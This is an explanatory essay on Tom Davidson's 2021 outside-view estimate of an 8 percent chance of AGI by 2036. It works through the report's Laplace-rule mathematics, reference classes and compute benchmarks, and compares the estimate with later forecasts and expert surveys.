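# How Outside-View Estimates of AGI from 2020–2022 Compare with Later Progress and Forecasts

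## Outside-view estimates of AGI and how a probability can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, which is usually dated to the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ widely. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That probability is at least four times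 Davidson's 8 percent, even though the deadline is nine years earlier and the milestone is, if anything, harder.

The 2021 figure may have been a mistake, but comparing it with later forecasts takes some care, because Davidson deliberately left out most of the evidence that the later forecasters used, and 2036 is still ten years away.

### Outside view, inside view and prior

Suppose a family wants to know how long an extension to their house will take. The builder estimates one month for the foundations, two for the walls and roof, and two for everything indoors, for a total of five months. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case. A neighbour instead asks how long the builder's last twenty extensions took, and learns that only two were done in five months. This is an outside view, a forecast based only on how similar efforts have gone in the past. The twenty extensions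 are the reference class, the past cases the forecaster treats as similar.

The family uses the reference class to estimate a 10 percent chance of being finished in five months. This is their prior, the probability they hold before considering a given body of evidence, here the plans and the site. They then learn that the windows are already in the builder's yard and the ground is good, so they raise their estimate to 20 percent. Once they have used everything they know, their estimate is an all-things-considered probability.

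The neighbour's method has a good record. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Flyvbjerg found similar optimism in large construction projects, where costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail and 20 percent for roads.

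There were good reasons both to want an outside view of AGI and to distrust it. Flyvbjerg conceded that the method can miss outcomes without historical precedent, and that a suitable reference class is hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. AGI is close to the worst case on both counts. Kahneman, in remarks that appear in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), suggested looking at several reference classes and thinking harder if they disagree. Davidson used four, including the ambitious goals of scientific fields and notable mathematical conjectures, but they provide much less evidence than a list of railways does. The class of technologies that transformed work and society, for example, has only two members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Davidson called the choice of classes highly subjective.

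In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people were using "outside view" for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction, and proposed that they stop using the term. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the November 2026 forecast, gave Davidson's four classes as an example of what someone could show when asked for reference classes. But Davidson's estimate also depends on extrapolating growth in the number of AI researchers and in the computation they use.

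Davidson marked off the permitted evidence with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one update a year: how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. What should this person believe in 2021? The 8 percent is an answer to that question, from a recluse who has never heard of a chess program or a language model. Davidson presented it as a reasonable degree of belief, not an objective chance, and as a prior that other evidence could move. (Strictly speaking it is already an updated probability, as a footnote concedes, because 64 years of failure have gone into it.)

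In the summary that Open Philanthropy published alongside the report, one table labels the 8 percent "all-things-considered". The label is easy to misread, because Davidson had just explained that the framework does not attempt all-things-considered probabilities. Here it means only a weighted average over several versions of the model.

In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the same organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave an all-things-considered view that drew on Davidson's report, expert surveys and other models. He put the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's central figures for those years were 8, 13 and 20 percent. The prior and the overall view are far apart for 2060 but could be close for 2036, though "more than 10 percent" is only a lower bound.

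### Median dates and probabilities by a date

Some forecasters give the probability of AGI by a particular date, as Davidson did. Others give a median date, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Both can be read from a single curve whose height in any year is the probability that AGI has arrived by then. The curve starts near zero and never falls, and the median is the year when it reaches 50 percent.

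The research group Epoch AI did this for a number of forecasts, including Davidson's and the "biological anchors" model of Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy. Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with computation in nature, such as in the human brain.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10 percent date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 6% | 11% | 20% | 2044 | after 2100 |
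| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2031 | 2052 |

These forecasts are similar in the 2030 column, but their medians are at least 48 years apart.

The median year of a forecast can be roughly estimated from a few points on its probability curve. The biological anchors curve rises 31 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, or about 0.6 a year. Reaching 50 percent takes another three percentage points after 2050, which at that rate means five years and a median of 2055. The median in the table is 2052 because the real curve is steeper at the start of the interval than at the end. A single point is not enough to estimate the median, since a forecast of 8 percent by 2036 fits a median of 2045 as well as one of 2300.

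Filling in the missing parts of a curve can also go wrong. Epoch AI fitted a curve to Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 but ignored his figure for 2036, which was only "more than 10 percent." The fitted curve gave a 24 percent chance by 2030 and reached 10 percent in 2024. Epoch AI warned that the fit would miss some of what Karnofsky believed.

A third number, the single most likely year, can also confuse readers, because a year can be more likely than any other and still be quite unlikely. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the Guardian among the newspapers that had implied the authors were confident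 of 2027.

Comparing the two forecasts over the same period also widens the opening contrast. Davidson's 8 percent covers the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036, an average of half a percentage point a year. Lifland and colleagues put 35 to 65 percent on a period of less than fourteen months. For 2027 alone, the two forecasts therefore differ by a factor of very roughly a hundred, whereas their headline probabilities differ by a factor of four to eight.

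Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) writes the 8 percent as a conditional probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 given that nobody has built it yet, which for Davidson meant by the end of 2020. Each further year without AGI shortens the time left and counts as another failure. When Davidson ruled out AGI until the end of 2028, the figure for 2036 roughly halved. The same method would therefore no longer give 8 percent today, even if every other input had stayed the same.

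### Different milestones under one name

This arithmetic is of little use when the forecasts concern different things, as they often do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists what people may mean by AI "timelines": the first system with some set of capabilities, a visible effect on the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. These events could be years apart.

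Definitions of the AI system itself vary too. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its consequences, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, used a test in which the system must pass for human under hostile questioning, in competition with a person from the top 5 percent who can consult experts. A machine that passed this test but cost far more than the person would not be AGI in Davidson's sense.

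If milestone A requires milestone B, A cannot be more probable than B by the same date. Lifland and colleagues call their milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A system that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also be AGI, provided it cost no more than the humans. Leaving cost aside, anyone who gives that system a 35 percent chance before 2028 must give AGI at least 35 percent by 2036. The difference in definitions therefore does not explain the disagreement with Davidson's 8 percent.

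The rule does not help in this way with the November forecast's other milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with such a system would, roughly, rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters all thought this milestone likely to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. But such a system might be poor at law or at running a factory. The forecasters relied heavily on evidence that AI is speeding up research at one AI company, Anthropic. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not show how hard the next step is. People who expect that step to be slow usually point to the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. Using the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher as a date for AGI assumes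 that they are wrong.

Another weakness of Davidson's method is that its reference classes, such as "ambitious goal of a scientific field", are so broad that they would fit a somewhat easier or harder goal equally well. Davidson acknowledged that the inputs might not change if the milestone changed slightly. A careful definition of AGI therefore does less than one would hope to clarify what the 8 percent is a probability of.

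### Judging the forecast before 2036

Davidson's 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 is about the chance of throwing a total of four with two dice. AGI arriving in 2030 would not prove the estimate wrong, just as a single four does not prove that the dice are loaded. If 2036 passes without AGI, that will be consistent with 8 percent, but also with 1 percent or 30 percent. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. It can still be evidence for or against other forecasts, and the strength of that evidence depends on the rival forecasts. Rain forecasts are easier to judge, because a forecaster may give an 8 percent chance on hundreds of days, and we can check whether it rained on about 8 percent of them. We can't do this for the first arrival of AGI, which can happen only once.

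Before a forecast's target date, we can still examine its inputs, related forecasts that have already resolved, and its reasoning given the evidence available when it was made.

Some of Davidson's inputs are predictions about measurable quantities. In the central case, the number of AI researchers grows by 11 percent a year, and spending on the computation for developing an AI system reaches $1 billion by 2036. Actual figures can exceed such predictions long before the deadline. The most important input, however, is the chance of AGI in the first year of effort, which Davidson set at 1 in 300 and which cannot be measured. The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance, since an input can be far off and barely change the result.

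Forecasts with earlier deadlines are another kind of evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, as did Todd. These results should lower one's trust in forecasts of slow progress from the same people. They are less direct evidence about Davidson's estimate, because the recluse in the thought experiment made no predictions about AI capabilities. A forecaster could also greatly underestimate progress on test scores and still be right that the last steps to AGI will take a long time.

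Whether 8 percent was a sensible estimate in March 2021 depends only on what could be known then. We can ask whether the number followed from the evidence Davidson used, and whether it was wise to exclude the rest. Davidson acknowledged that he had left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI and how fast it was improving, and wrote that some people consider this the most important evidence. He thought the model's probabilities for the next few years were too high, because the best systems of the day were nowhere near running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research.

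## How a 2021 report arrived at 8 percent by 2036

The recluse in Davidson's thought experiment hears only about research effort and the continued absence of AGI, but may also use common sense and a general knowledge of history. The recluse may reason that a serious scientific field is working towards AGI and that such fields often reach ambitious goals, but not that today's programs are still far from AGI.

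The year 2036 comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which gave at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would support this estimate, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1 percent or more. Davidson used the same deadline so that readers could compare the two estimates.

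The comparison is loose because Karnofsky counted AI as transformative if it caused a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI might do that by speeding up science, even if it lacked many human abilities. Karnofsky also took an inside view. Expert surveys and trend extrapolation gave him little to go on, so he relied more on long discussions, which the recluse can't have, with three AI researchers about recent progress and remaining obstacles. One of the researchers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

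### Laplace's rule and the first year of research

Davidson started from a puzzle posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Two or three sunrises don't justify certainty, even though the sun rose on 100 percent of those days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, treated every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset, and updated on the sunrises. His answer was (N+1)/(N+2), which is the share of successes you would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

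For AGI the record contains only failures. If each year of research is one trial, then after N failures the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N+2). There were 64 failures from 1957 to 2020, which gives 1/66 for 2021. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That is about 80 percent, which leaves 20 percent for AGI by 2036.

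The same rule gives absurd answers for the 1950s. N is 0 before any failures, so the participants at Dartmouth should have given AGI a probability of 1/2 within a year and 10/11, or 91 percent, within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial lasts. It falls to 83 percent with two-year trials and rises to 99 percent with one-month trials.

This early optimism still affects the figure for 2036. Under Laplace's rule, the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But the recluse already had another reason for doubt in 1956, because very ambitious research projects rarely succeed quickly. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 in Laplace's formula with a number m, so that the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N+m). The first-trial probability is then 1/m, compared with 1/2 under Laplace's rule.

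The chance of success within the next k trials follows in the same way as before. The next trial fails with probability (N+m−1)/(N+m), the one after it with probability (N+m)/(N+m+1), and the product of k such fractions collapses to (N+m−1)/(N+m+k−1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of AGI within k trials = k / (N+m+k−1).

With N = 64 and k = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent, for m = 300 and 16/179, or 8.9 percent, for m = 100. It also gives the probability that each value of m would have implied in 1956, when N was 0.

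| First-trial probability | Years to reach even odds, seen from 1956 | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 9% | 1.5% |

The long failure to build AGI, often cited as evidence that it must be far off, lowers the forecast much more for someone who expected quick success than for someone who expected centuries of work. For someone who starts from 1/300, 64 failures lower the annual chance only to 1/364. Without counting those failures, the chance for a sixteen-year period would be 5.1 percent instead of 4.2. For someone who starts from Laplace's 1/2, the failures lower the sixteen-year chance from 94 percent to 20. Davidson concluded that the record so far tends to rule out probabilities above 15 percent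 for 2036 but cannot by itself justify going below about 5, so a forecast of 1 percent in this framework requires assuming from the start that AGI is extremely hard.

Two other inputs matter less. The first is the start date, which sets the number of failures. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a very large budget could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have, raises the estimate from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Moving it back to 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the estimate to 0.2 percent, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the millennia before 1956 added up to only 139 trials, and the result was 3.1 percent.

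The other input is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's formula uses one. Using a half instead would make each real failure count double and lower the 4.2 percent estimate to 3.6 percent. Davidson considered any value between a half and one reasonable, and mostly used one.

### The four reference classes

Almost everything therefore depends on the first-trial probability. The four reference classes are Davidson's attempt to pin it down.

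Davidson gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Physicists had built an atom bomb by 1945, though in 1930 they did not know about the strong nuclear force. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, though nobody had made a sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900. Davidson listed eleven achievements of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. An optimist might give AGI an even chance within 50 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/50. Because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, he also gave a conservative estimate of 25 percent within 100 years, or 1/300. As a lower bound, the summary published by Open Philanthropy uses at least 5 percent within the first 50 years, or roughly 1/1000. The full report goes down to 1/3000.

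The historical rate of technologies that transformed work and society gives an upper bound on AGI's first-trial probability. If only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions count, the crude rate is two in ten thousand years. Davidson assumed instead that the chance of such a development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so a year with 2 percent improvement has twice the chance of a year with 1 percent. Because technology now advances much faster than in antiquity, the chance for 1957 is between 1/130 and 1/40 under this assumption. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind, so its first-trial probability should not exceed about 1/100.

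A second upper bound comes from other technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If AGI deserves some probability because a scientific field is pursuing it, then so do those technologies. Suppose there are ten potentially transformative goals. Giving each a high annual chance of success would imply many transformative breakthroughs every decade, which is not what we see. Davidson expected fewer than half a success per decade from the ten together and derived a limit of 1/100. Expecting fewer than a quarter of a success lowered the limit to 1/300. He considered the idea highly relevant in principle but put very little weight on the numbers.

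Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. The research project AI Impacts had collected notable conjectures without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Developing AGI might resemble solving a conjecture if it needs one deep insight, but Davidson doubted this and called the class the least informative of the four.

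| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goal of a scientific field | at least 1/1000 | at least 1% | at least 7% | most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | at most about 1/100 | at most 9% | at most 33% | some |
| Other technologies that fields are pursuing | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | at most 33% | little |
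| Notable mathematical conjecture | about 1/170 | 6% | 25% | least |

These weights are words because Davidson did not find a precise formula for combining the classes useful. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and, if he had to pick a number, "~1/300, perhaps higher". (Epoch AI's explainer gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 percent, but that is the resulting chance by 2036. The input is a third of a percent.)

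The input that matters most, 1/300, is a judgement about what AGI resembles. Davidson described all the supporting arguments as fairly weak and thought that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. A factor of three either way covers nearly his whole preferred range. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. A forecaster who gave weight to the ancient ambitions could end up with a much lower number.

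### Counting researchers instead of years

In the calculation so far, a year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand work on AI. The recluse knows how many researchers there are and should use that number, so Davidson defined a second kind of trial, a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI since the field began.

The model counts each fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years as a trial. If each researcher-year were a trial instead, the number of trials per year would grow exponentially with the field, and the model would still give AGI a high chance of arriving the following year even after a thousand years of failure. Percentage increases also suit someone who has no idea whether AGI needs a thousand researcher-years or a hundred million.

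An economic argument also supports measuring research in percentage increases. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, the rate of technological improvement equals a constant times the number of researchers times the current level of technology raised to some power φ. If φ is below 1, as twentieth-century data suggest, the level of technology grows as a power of total researcher-years, so each 1 percent increase in that total improves technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson also assumed that each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. One could dispute this, for instance by arguing that later improvements are more likely to produce AGI than earlier ones.

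The method also needs a first-trial probability for the new trials. Davidson assumed that the reference classes describe a typical research field, in which the number of researchers grows by 4.3 percent a year. In such a field, counting researchers should give the same answer as counting years. AI was growing by about 11 percent a year, judging by the number of papers, so each calendar year counted as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure therefore become 160 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The formula then gives 40/(160+300+39), or 8 percent.

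Fast growth adds both past failures and future chances, but its net effect is to raise the estimate. Because 1/300 is so low, a hundred extra failures barely lower the estimate, while two and a half times as many chances raise it almost in proportion. The result still depends on what growth rate counts as typical. If an ordinary field grows by 8.6 percent a year, the high end for individual fields in the data Davidson used, AI's growth is less exceptional and the estimate drops to 5.1 percent. His range for this version was 2 to 15 percent.

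### Counting computation

The third kind of trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute yet used to train a single AI system, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). This version gave the highest probabilities. Chips had been getting cheaper for decades, developers had recently begun to spend far more on them, and Davidson expected both trends to continue in some form. He assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in his low case and $100 billion in his high case.

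Davidson still had to decide how much computation was equivalent to one of the original trials, and he tried several methods. One used an exchange rate between computation and research. OpenAI had found that over seven years better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled in the same period. Doubling research was therefore equivalent to about five doublings of computation, and a 20 percent increase in computation counted as one trial. Davidson admitted that, strictly speaking, the recluse should know nothing about ImageNet, and said he was using the result only as a light anchor.

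He took a dollar's worth of computation as the starting point for 1956. Between then and the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, training compute grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. At roughly a dozen trials per order of magnitude, that growth amounts to a little over 200 failed trials. The low spending assumption adds about 40 trials by 2036 and gives a 7 percent probability of AGI by that year, while the high one adds nearly twice as many trials and gives 13 percent.

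The other methods used biological benchmarks. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson, had estimated that matching the human brain might take 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a person's brain would perform around 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The lifetime benchmark assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers use that much computation to train one system. The evolution benchmark assumes the same chance at 10⁴¹ operations, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of how many operations all nervous systems performed over the history of animal life that led to humans.

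The evolution benchmark also assumes that AGI can't be developed with fewer than about 10²¹ operations, the amount needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks. Developers would presumably have to run one for at least that long to find its faults. Failures to build AGI with less computation therefore don't lower the estimate. GPT-3 had already used about 300 times this minimum.

In a final variant, Davidson dropped the repeated trials and spread 80 percent of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, 4 percent for each. He left the other 20 percent for the possibility that AGI requires more computation than evolution used. This distribution suits someone who thinks AGI is very likely by the time computation reaches the upper end, a belief that is hard to represent with the trial formula.

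| How computation enters | AGI by 2036, low spending | AGI by 2036, high spending |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with research | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime benchmark | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution benchmark | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

The evolution benchmark gives a higher probability than the lifetime benchmark, even though it requires 10¹⁷ times as much computation, because the two have different start dates. Under the lifetime benchmark, AGI already had about an even chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence is surprising and lowers the estimate. Under the evolution benchmark, the period in which AGI could arrive had only just begun, so there was almost no record of failure to lower the estimate.

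Giving all four methods and both spending levels about equal weight produced a central estimate of 15 percent. Davidson called the biological hypotheses, which rely on claims about brains and evolution, highly speculative. He did not literally believe any of them and conceded that they depart somewhat from the spirit of the outside-view exercise. Without them, the exchange rate alone would have given about 10 percent, so they account for part of the extra probability from computation.

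### Combining the versions

The separate versions now give 4, 8 and 15 percent. In the central case, Davidson put a starting weight of 30 percent on each way of counting trials and the remaining 10 percent on the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He gave half of the weight on computation to the evolution benchmark.

These weights are for 1956, so the recluse has to update them too. AGI had not arrived by 2020, so versions that gave it a high probability of arriving by then should lose weight relative to the others. The recluse multiplies each starting weight by the probability that the version gave to no AGI by 2020, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

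The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler mixture, with 20 percent on AGI being impossible and 80 percent on calendar years with a first-trial probability of 1/300. If AGI is impossible, its absence is certain, so that weight stays at 0.20. Under the calendar-year version, 64 years without AGI had a probability of 299/363, or 82 percent, so that version's weight falls from 0.80 to 0.66. Rescaling the two weights to sum to 1 raises the weight on impossibility from 20 to 23 percent. The weight on a version that counts researchers would fall further, because the same failure would have been only about 65 percent likely.

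Because of this updating, a higher first-trial probability can lead to a lower chance of AGI by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/10 instead of 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises from 20 percent in 1956 to 67 percent by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is lower than it would be with 1/50. Davidson found such a large change implausible and treated it as a reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

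Updating the weights changes the result little in the central case. The starting weights put 30 percent on each of the estimates of 4, 8 and 15 percent, which gives an average of 8.1 percent. The full calculation gives 7.5 percent, which Davidson reported as 8 because he considered only the first significant figure meaningful.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
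| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low case also assumes slower growth in research effort, and the high case assumes faster growth. Davidson described both as quite extreme, because each pushes several independent inputs in the same direction. The range of 1 to 18 percent therefore marks what he considered defensible and is not a calculated interval containing, say, 90 percent of the probability. He set the weights by intuition.

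The estimated probability of AGI reaches 8 percent after 16 years, in 2036, but only 20 percent after another 64 years, in 2100. Part of the reason is that each failure lowers the chance that the next trial will succeed. Davidson also assumed that research and spending would grow more slowly after 2036, which leaves fewer trials per year.

He also ran the central case assuming no AGI by the end of 2025, which has since proved correct. That assumption lowered the estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent.

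### Limits and objections

Davidson excluded even the modest claim that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were too weak, along with the opinions of AI researchers. He did say how some of the excluded evidence would change the estimate. Surveys of researchers, which gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than he did, should raise it for anyone who trusts them. Cotra's work on computation should also raise it slightly. Economic history could raise or lower it, since growth in the United States has been remarkably steady for 150 years, but some models of the much longer record predict an acceleration.

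He also named cases in which his method would be pointless, such as forecasting the release of the next iPhone when Apple has announced the date, or forecasting the number of transistors on a chip, which one can measure and extrapolate. The method is for cases where we don't know how far a project is from completion, so anyone who thinks the distance to AGI can be measured has reason to give the 8 percent less weight.

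An obvious objection is that research isn't a series of independent trials, because progress builds on earlier progress. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, yet the formula gives the first year the highest probability. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's explainer argued that the whole approach is useless because a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability.

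Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but said it hardly affects the result. To test this, he split AGI into several independent parts that must all be finished, and adjusted the inputs to keep the chance of success within the first 100 years at about 25 percent. Success in the early years became much less likely, as it should. But the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent with one part to 5.4 with two and 6.9 with a hundred, because keeping the 100-year total fixed moved probability from the early decades to later ones. When the parts had to be finished one after another, the annual chance after about 50 years was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

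This reply works only if one has no idea how many parts remain. Davidson also applied Laplace's 20 percent to a case in which three independent parts were all still missing after 64 years of attempts. The chance of finishing all three by 2036 is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Using this much lower figure requires someone to look at AI, identify the three missing parts, and be right that progress on one is no evidence of progress on the others. The recluse can't identify the parts, and people who can look at AI still disagree about what they are and whether they are independent.

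His more general defence was that the formula can be treated simply as a curve showing how much effort AGI might need, without any mention of trials. He argued that any other smooth curve reflecting the same judgements about difficulty, past failure and future effort would give a figure for 2036 within a factor of two of the formula's. He called this argument inconclusive and discussed it at greater length in a reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the report's academic reviewers.

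In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson, another reviewer, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state all their assumptions in the opening pages, with papers that make readers dig for them. The 2021 report's central case gives 15 percent weight to a late start date, but readers learn only from a footnote that all of this weight belongs to the evolution benchmark, which is one of the most speculative parts of the report and pushes the result upwards.

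Another reviewer thought the central estimate, then around 7 percent, was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but would not have bet money on it. The reviewer was partly worried about events that no list of factors would include, such as a government turning against AI research or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to a breakthrough. Either event would change the chance of success from one year to the next.

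The same reviewer mainly objected that a single number doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. You would give heads a probability of one half for both a coin you know is fair and a coin you know nothing about, yet you might reasonably act differently on them. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted probabilities and choose the action that limits regret.

In reply, Davidson gave a small example in which the two approaches lead to different decisions. Suppose safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while doing nothing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted models, four imply that AGI is far and one implies that it is near. The research then has an expected value of 3/5, so someone who maximises expected value does nothing. Someone who wants to limit the worst regret invests in the research, because investing risks a regret of only 1, compared with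 2 for doing nothing. Davidson accepted that combining everything into one probability had been a substantive choice, and left the comparison of decision rules to later work.

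## What other forecasters said between 2020 and 2022

Davidson's estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 was on the low side for its time, but not an outlier. Other forecasts from 2020 to early 2023, converted to the same year, range from about 4 percent to a little over 40 percent. His estimate of 20 percent by 2100 was more unusual, since most groups that made forecasts for that year gave a probability of two thirds or more.

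When Davidson's report came out in March 2021, there were few figures to compare it with. Karnofsky collected the main ones later that year. A survey of AI researchers implied a probability of about 20 percent by 2036, and Cotra's biological anchors model implied more than 10 percent. Karnofsky listed both as probability estimates but put Davidson's 8 percent under a separate heading, "Angles on the burden of proof". He used it to argue that we shouldn't be too surprised if transformative AI came soon, because the field was young and investment in it was growing fast.

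It was also high for a forecast of its kind. Epoch AI reviewed two other outside-view models. One started from a guess at the share of the necessary insights that researchers had already found, and assumed that the rest would arrive at the same steady rate as major discoveries since 1945. It gave 4 percent by 2030 and 8 percent by 2050, compared with Davidson's 6 and 11. The other built on Robin Hanson's work on how many times the world economy doubled between past shifts to much better modes of production. It gave 3 and 8 percent. (Epoch AI's figures for this model don't quite fit together, because they also show it reaching 10 percent in 2042.)

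Eight Epoch AI staff members rated how much they trusted each of five models. On average, they gave half the weight to biological anchors and 28 percent to Davidson's model. But one gave Davidson's model three times as much weight as biological anchors, and another gave it a tenth as much.

### Two questions to the same researchers

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts sent its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, a rate of 17 percent.

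Most respondents who answered a question about human-level AI estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This milestone is harder to reach than AGI in Davidson's sense because "every task" includes physical work.

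AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers in its 2022 survey and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, later gave 2060 for the same survey, and 2029 as the year when the average reached 10 percent. The 50 percent year had hardly changed since the 2016 survey, when it was 2061. It was also 2060 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which surveyed researchers in 2019 with somewhat different wording. GPT-3 came out between the 2019 and 2022 surveys and had no visible effect on the result.

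Another random group of researchers first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated, and finally estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. On average, they put the probability of this at 10 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by 2164.

The median forecasts for machines doing every task and every occupation are 104 years apart, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ so much. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without disruption, and thinking about particular jobs may have made those asked about occupations more cautious. Researchers who named a year for a given probability also expected machine intelligence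 sooner than those who gave a probability for a given year. Davidson's forecast also gives probabilities for given years.

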